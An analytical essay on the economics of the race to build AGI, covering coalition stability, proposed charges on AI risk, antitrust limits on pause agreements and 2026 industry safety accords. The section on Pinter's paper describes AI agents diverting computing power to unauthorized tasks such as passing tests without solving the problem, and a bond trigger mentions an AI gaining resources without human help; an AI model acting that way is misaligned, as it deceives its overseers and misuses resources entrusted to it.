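Different beliefs about safety can make matters worse. Suppose each player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Leading then seems to reduce the expected loss by 10, which is more than the cost of deployment, so each player would rush to deploy even a system worth nothing. Here, a larger possible loss speeds up the race. An agreement would have to overcome each player's belief about the other, whereas Chander and Tulkens assumed that all players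 know one another's payoffs.

### Whether the winner takes everything

Tan's figures depend on the assumption that the follower gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely. A RAND report on early leads in AGI sets out two views. One is that rivals can invest and imitate, so a lead erodes, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. The other is that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that would let a leader keep its advantage permanently.

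The answer greatly affects the incentive to move first. If the follower in the example keeps 30 percent of the prize, neither player prefers to lead until V reaches 25. If the follower keeps about 42 percent, that threshold rises to 60, which is also the point at which deployment is jointly good for the players. The players could achieve this by agreeing in advance to share the prize through a side payment from the winner to the loser. Tan recommends such clauses together with a liability for unsafe deployment. In theory, a liability of twice the loss, 200 in the example, would also raise the threshold to 60, but Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe.

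### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety reduces the chance that AGI ends in disaster. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

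They also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms continue because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

As a simplified example, suppose the firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, but there is a 20 percent chance that the race ends in a disaster, in which case each firm loses 100 and nobody wins the prize. With five firms, each has an expected gain of 16 from the prize and an expected loss of 20 from the disaster, for a total of −4. A firm that dropped out would still face the expected loss of 20 if the others carried on, so it stays in. With three firms, each has an expected total of about 6.7. This example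 keeps the danger fixed, whereas in the paper it rises as the industry fragments.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms compete. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. Once the market is above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

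This model keeps the central feature of a shared risk, that nobody escapes the harm by staying out. But the danger depends on how a firm divides its resources, so a unit of activity no longer carries a fixed amount of risk. A charge on size or speed alone could fail to account for that division.

Outsiders also react differently from those in the pollution game. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This makes partial agreements more useful, and it also makes a breakaway group more confident, because it can restrain itself and expect outsiders to follow. Helm's and Flåm's proofs rely on outsiders not cutting back when a coalition forms, so applying the proofs to such a race requires further argument.

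### Whether a breach would be detected in time

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies an agreement between two rival powers. AI chips would guarantee compliance through a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or block uses that break the agreed rules.

In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and both race. The winner gets W, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If c is the probability of catastrophe and q the probability that the first side to cheat would win a race that avoids one, neither side gains by cheating as long as

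W × (1 − c) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W might be at most 1.5 and c at least 0.1. At those values, cheating is unattractive if q is below 0.74. Quick detection would keep q close to 0.5, because neither side would have time to build much of a lead. They also say that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable whatever the chance of winning. They put the threshold at 1/W, which would be two thirds here, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W, or one third.

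The condition has the same form as the gamma test, since the other side responds to a departure by acting in its own interest. It also shows when side payments help. Suppose one side is ahead and would have an 80 percent chance of winning a race. It would expect 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from an equal agreement, while the other side would expect only 0.27 from racing. If the side that is behind offered concessions worth between 0.08 and 0.73, both would do better than by racing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest such concessions but do not calculate a range.

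Concessions cannot make up for slow detection. If whoever cheats first has a 90 percent chance of winning, each side can expect about 1.2 from cheating. Keeping both from cheating would take about 2.4 in total, but the agreement is worth only 2. The core of the running example was empty for the same reason when outsiders stayed together.

If chips enforced the rules directly, a country that found a way round the rules would have a large advantage over rivals whose chips still enforced them. Chips used only for verification avoid this problem because they leave both sides free to respond quickly, but that freedom means a collapse of the agreement could set off a sudden and dangerous race.

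Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their results are sensitive to W, and that states would probably prefer losing to a rival over a catastrophe. If losing is worth more than 0, a race is less frightening and the agreement is less stable than the inequality implies.

### Three developers

It is unclear whether anyone has published a calculation of the core for competing AI developers. The closest work may be *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns agents that cooperate without contact because their decisions are correlated. It defines an alpha-core and shows that the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, can fall outside this core even when it is not empty.

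A single prize can break an agreement among three developers. Suppose any two who pool their efforts win a prize worth 10, and a developer on its own gets nothing. If all three cooperate, they win the same 10, plus a safety gain of G because nobody is racing them.

Each pair must receive at least 10. Adding up the three pairs' demands counts every developer twice, so

2 × (10 + G) ≥ 30,

which means that G must be at least 5. The core is empty if the safety gain is worth less than half of the prize. At exactly 5, the only stable division gives each developer 5.

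If G is 2, the three developers have 12 to divide. An equal split gives each 4, but any two could get 5 each by excluding the third. The excluded developer could then tempt one of the pair to change partners, as in Shapley and Shubik's garbage game. A different assumption about outsiders would not make the agreement stable, because a pair faces only one outsider and a single developer gets nothing in any case. Either an outside subsidy of 3 or a charge of 2 on any pair that left would make it stable.

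Having more developers can make the condition easier or harder to meet. If winning takes k of n developers, G must be at least 10 × (n/k − 1). With five developers, the minimum is 2.5 if winning takes four of them and about 6.7 if it takes three, so an agreement is more fragile when a small group can win without the rest.

The safety gain depends on what the developers would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose that all three together win 10, but if a pair leaves, its race with the third developer ends in catastrophe with some probability. In a catastrophe the prize is lost, and each developer may also suffer its own loss. The core is non-empty as long as a pair can expect no more than two thirds of 10 by leaving.

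| Further loss to each developer | Smallest chance of catastrophe at which the core is non-empty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 3% |

The shared loss does not affect Tan's comparison between leading and following, but it counts here because a pair that leaves starts a race that would not otherwise happen. Only the developers' own losses count, so harm to the public, however large, does not change any of these figures unless a law or contract makes the developers pay for it.

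## Charging AI developers for the risk they add

An agreement among AI developers would leave out harm to the public, but a charge on the developers could account for it. In theory, the charge should equal the shadow price of risk, including the public's losses. Nobody can observe a unit of AI risk directly, so each proposal puts its charge on something easier to observe, such as computing power, a business deal or an insured loss.

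### Permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph proposes a permit system modelled on Europe's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Computing power is easy to count because cloud providers already meter it by the hour.

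The number of permits a developer needs also depends on a risk multiplier, which reflects independent evaluations of its safeguards. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of computing power and permits cost 4 each. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 pays 200 and one with a multiplier of 1.5 pays 600, so the second would save money by matching the first one's safeguards if doing so cost less than 400.

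The auction money would pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them. In the pollution examples, the players most likely to refuse an agreement joined because they received permits. For AI, the most important of these players are probably the countries where the leading developers work, and they would receive little of the money under Christoph's scheme.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". One difficulty is that developers also use computing power to make their systems safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had already modelled what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

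(computing power for safety)^α / (performance)^θ,

where performance is proportional to (computing power for performance)^β. When developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. In other words, better performance must make safety harder to achieve quickly enough to outweigh the benefit of extra safety work.

Suppose α and β are both ½, and a higher price makes every developer halve both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 1.5 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does, so a regulator could not be sure which case applied.

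They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small. Rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, and a large one amounts to creating a monopoly.

Trading causes another problem if the danger depends mainly on the most capable system. Four developers might start with six permits each, and one might then buy the other 18. Total computing power would stay the same, but the largest project would be four times as big. The regulator would then have to limit individual training runs as well as the total.

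A market with few traders also gives developers a reason to buy permits just to keep them from rivals. Suppose a permit is worth 5 to one developer, but its use would reduce a rival's profits by 6. The rival would pay up to 6 for the permit and leave it unused. This reduces risk, but it also protects the rival's market at its customers' expense. A charge at a fixed price would avoid the problem because nobody could buy up the supply.

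Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties. If a permit costs 4 and auditors catch one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 for each missing permit. Even then, a developer could split a large job into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Christoph acknowledges this but still thinks imperfect pricing is better than none.

### A fee on deals between developers

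*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary organization that would help AI developers share computing power, data and research. Because such deals speed up development, the organization would charge the developers a fee equal to the extra expected harm. It would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

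The proposal builds on Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI. If safety research has τ years before deployment and succeeds at rate λ, the probability that AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ). The fee is

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, k is the factor by which a deal multiplies the value of the partners' projects, and μ is the rate at which that value grows anyway.

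For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and τ is 10 years, so AGI has a 63 percent chance of being safe. Two developers have projects worth $1 trillion each, growing at 50 percent a year, and a deal would make each worth 10 percent more. The deal brings deployment forward by about 0.2 years, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If each developer would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the fee is about $15 billion. The deal brings them $200 billion, so they would pay the fee.

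This fee covers only the two partners' losses. If the public would lose another $50 trillion, the fee should be about $380 billion, and the deal would not go ahead. Kapelko would let participants set the fee through delegated voting, but they have little reason to vote for a fee that covers harm to the public.

The fee also has to be less than it would cost the developers to arrange a deal themselves. Once the organization has introduced them, they might deal with each other directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this from future deals. With one deal per period, exclusion would deter almost any developer if the fee were $15 billion, but if it were $150 billion, exclusion would deter only developers that value next period's profits at more than 75 percent of today's. Exclusion is also a weaker deterrent near the end of a race, when few deals remain.

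The research that the fees pay for might speed up AI. Kapelko proves that if too large a share of it does, safety research cannot win the race, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, very many deals are counterproductive if any of the funded research speeds up AI. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results have little correlation with general AI capability, but concedes that there is no agreed way to measure this for some kinds of research. There is also no standard measure of the harm the fee should cover.

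A developer that stays outside the scheme and races alone pays nothing, however fast it goes. Government programmes might also stay outside. Kapelko argues that the United States and China already refuse to cooperate on AI, so staying out would not spare them a fee they would otherwise have paid. But then the scheme would not charge them for the risk their race adds.

### Liability and catastrophe bonds

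Liability would charge developers directly for the harm they cause. But no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of damage, it could pay for only 2 percent of it. After a severe enough catastrophe, there might also be no court to order the payment.

Insurance collects money in advance, but *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that ordinary insurers cannot cover extreme AI risks. They have no stable record of past losses for setting premiums, and the losses from one catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital. The article instead proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money, which goes to pay for the damage.

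AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the fund each year. Investors would want four to six times that amount in addition, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent in total. Part of the payment would depend on an index of safety practices, to give the developer a reason to improve them.

The sums are small compared with the possible harm. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The bond market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

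The incentive is small too. At these prices, another percentage point of annual risk would cost a developer about $5 million a year. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the same percentage point adds $10 billion to the expected harm, or 2,000 times as much.

The bonds also need a rule for when they pay out. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without human help, would be faster, but events that reliably indicate a catastrophe are hard to define. The fund could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, though each developer would then bear part of the cost of its rivals' failures.

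AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to hold bonds as a condition of their licences, so that they could not refuse. It also expects the safety index to make extinction less likely. The bond price cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because investors have no reason to charge extra for a disaster after which nobody could repay them.

### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a windfall clause, under which developers pledge a large share of any extreme AI profits to good causes. The clause does not charge developers for the risk they add, but it makes winning less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether competing firms would want to sign.

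In the model, a firm's score in the race is its capability minus its level of safety, so being more cautious slows it down. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, and each firm values a rival's safe victory at 20 percent of its own. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner must donate 80 percent of the prize, and both firms value donated money at 80 percent of money they keep. Losing is then much less painful, so the leader can choose full safety and still win. If the whole prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84 and the other firm's from 0.05 to 0.68.

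The clause could take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that none would be alone in giving up profits. But after the race, the winner would get 0.84 by honouring the pledge and 1 by breaking it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Kapelko lists windfall clauses among the remedies that an outside authority must enforce.

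| Proposal | What the charge falls on | Who sets it | Where the money goes | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits (Christoph) | Computing power, adjusted for risk | A regulator sets the cap and the market sets the price | Audits and safety work in countries that lack them | Countries with leading developers |
| Fee on deals (Kapelko) | The speed-up from cooperation | The participants, by vote | Alignment research | Developers that work alone, and government programmes |
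| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Insured losses | Investors, partly guided by a safety index | Investors, or victims after a catastrophe | Developers, unless a licence requires cover |
| Windfall clause (Bova and colleagues) | The winner's profits | The firms that sign | Good causes | The winner, once the race is over |

### Measuring risk before anything goes wrong

Three of the four proposals require someone to estimate a developer's risk in advance. Unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, a unit of computing power can be almost harmless in one project and dangerous in another. AI Frontiers would build its safety index on the work of organizations that already test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Such tests can rank developers by their safeguards, but setting a charge also requires a probability of catastrophe and an estimate of the damage.

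*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, shows how much can depend on those estimates. It models companies whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to unauthorized tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. If total diversion is X, the probability of an economy-wide loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), the same formula as for the single catastrophe in the earlier examples.

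Market prices restrain diversion to some extent. When agents leave less computing power for production, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the computing power still used for production more profitable, which discourages diversion because the agents care partly about profit. But the prospect of a loss to the whole economy weakens this restraint, because it reduces expected profits without reducing the agents' reward for passing tests.

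The two effects can produce several equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of computing power under identical conditions. The chance of a common loss is 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the last. A charge based on the risk in one equilibrium could therefore be far too low or too high in another.

In Pinter's basic model, companies generally install too much AI capacity, so a small coordinated cut makes people better off. With two industries, however, a cut can do harm. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, which raises the price of software and draws software agents back to useful work.

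In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in the first industry raises welfare, while a charge on the second lowers it. Applying the same charge to both still raises welfare overall, because the gain in the first industry is larger than the loss in the second. But a uniform charge on computing power would discourage some investment that reduces risk.

Companies can also spend money on checking what their agents do. Pinter finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to these checks makes people better off, while adding checks without reducing capacity may not.

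To get realistic figures, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of computing power and that the annual chance of a common loss would be between 0.10 and 1.33 percent. None of these figures was measured. The highest central estimate of the risk is 13 times the lowest, so a charge proportional to the risk would vary just as widely. Two of the models' more adverse scenarios implied chances of about 68 and 83 percent.

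### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

The law can charge developers without any agreement among them, whereas a voluntary joint pause requires an agreement that American antitrust law may forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

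Safety might not be an acceptable defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But companies would still face years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

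The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, they have no agreement and face little legal risk, but none can count on the others to pause. A formal contract to pause would be riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict the others' output.

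The law therefore conflicts with what makes an agreement stable. Members need inspections to detect a breach and penalties to discourage one, but Felstead points out that both would help prove in court that an illegal agreement exists.

Side payments raise the same difficulty, since paying a rival to hold back is an agreement to limit output. The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), where drug companies had paid competitors to delay cheaper versions of their medicines. It held that such payments can violate antitrust law, but that courts must assess each case individually. Kapelko's scheme could also attract scrutiny, because competitors would jointly set a fee and exclude those who avoided it.

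Legal suspicion of agreements to slow down is justified, since they can also work as cartels. But Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, those who complied would not be conspiring. A charge set by law would have the same advantage, and legislators could include the public's losses in it.

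### What developers agreed to in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. The letter did not commit the companies to anything.

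Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that it called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

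Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow AI development. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead.

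On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check its internal controls, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

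The accord sets no price on risk, no cap on development and no penalty for leaving. It isn't legally enforceable, although its text allows for later laws based on the same measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

The signatories agreed on some deadlines when they met officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. The companies committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by then. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but they do not limit how fast it develops AI.

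Two statements on November 30 went further. In a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic made this decision alone, so the delay raised no question of an agreement, but it also did not limit Anthropic's rivals.

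Amodei also set out five principles for a federal law, because voluntary measures would not ensure that every company complied. Under these principles, UA.News reports, companies would have to assess risks before each new round of training and admit outside evaluators, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Such a ban would be a real penalty, and a legal duty would avoid the antitrust problem.

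A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Capping the most capable system suits a danger that depends mainly on the leader, but a regulator would need a reliable way to measure that system's abilities. Neither company's proposal was law in early December, and neither would charge developers for the risk they add.
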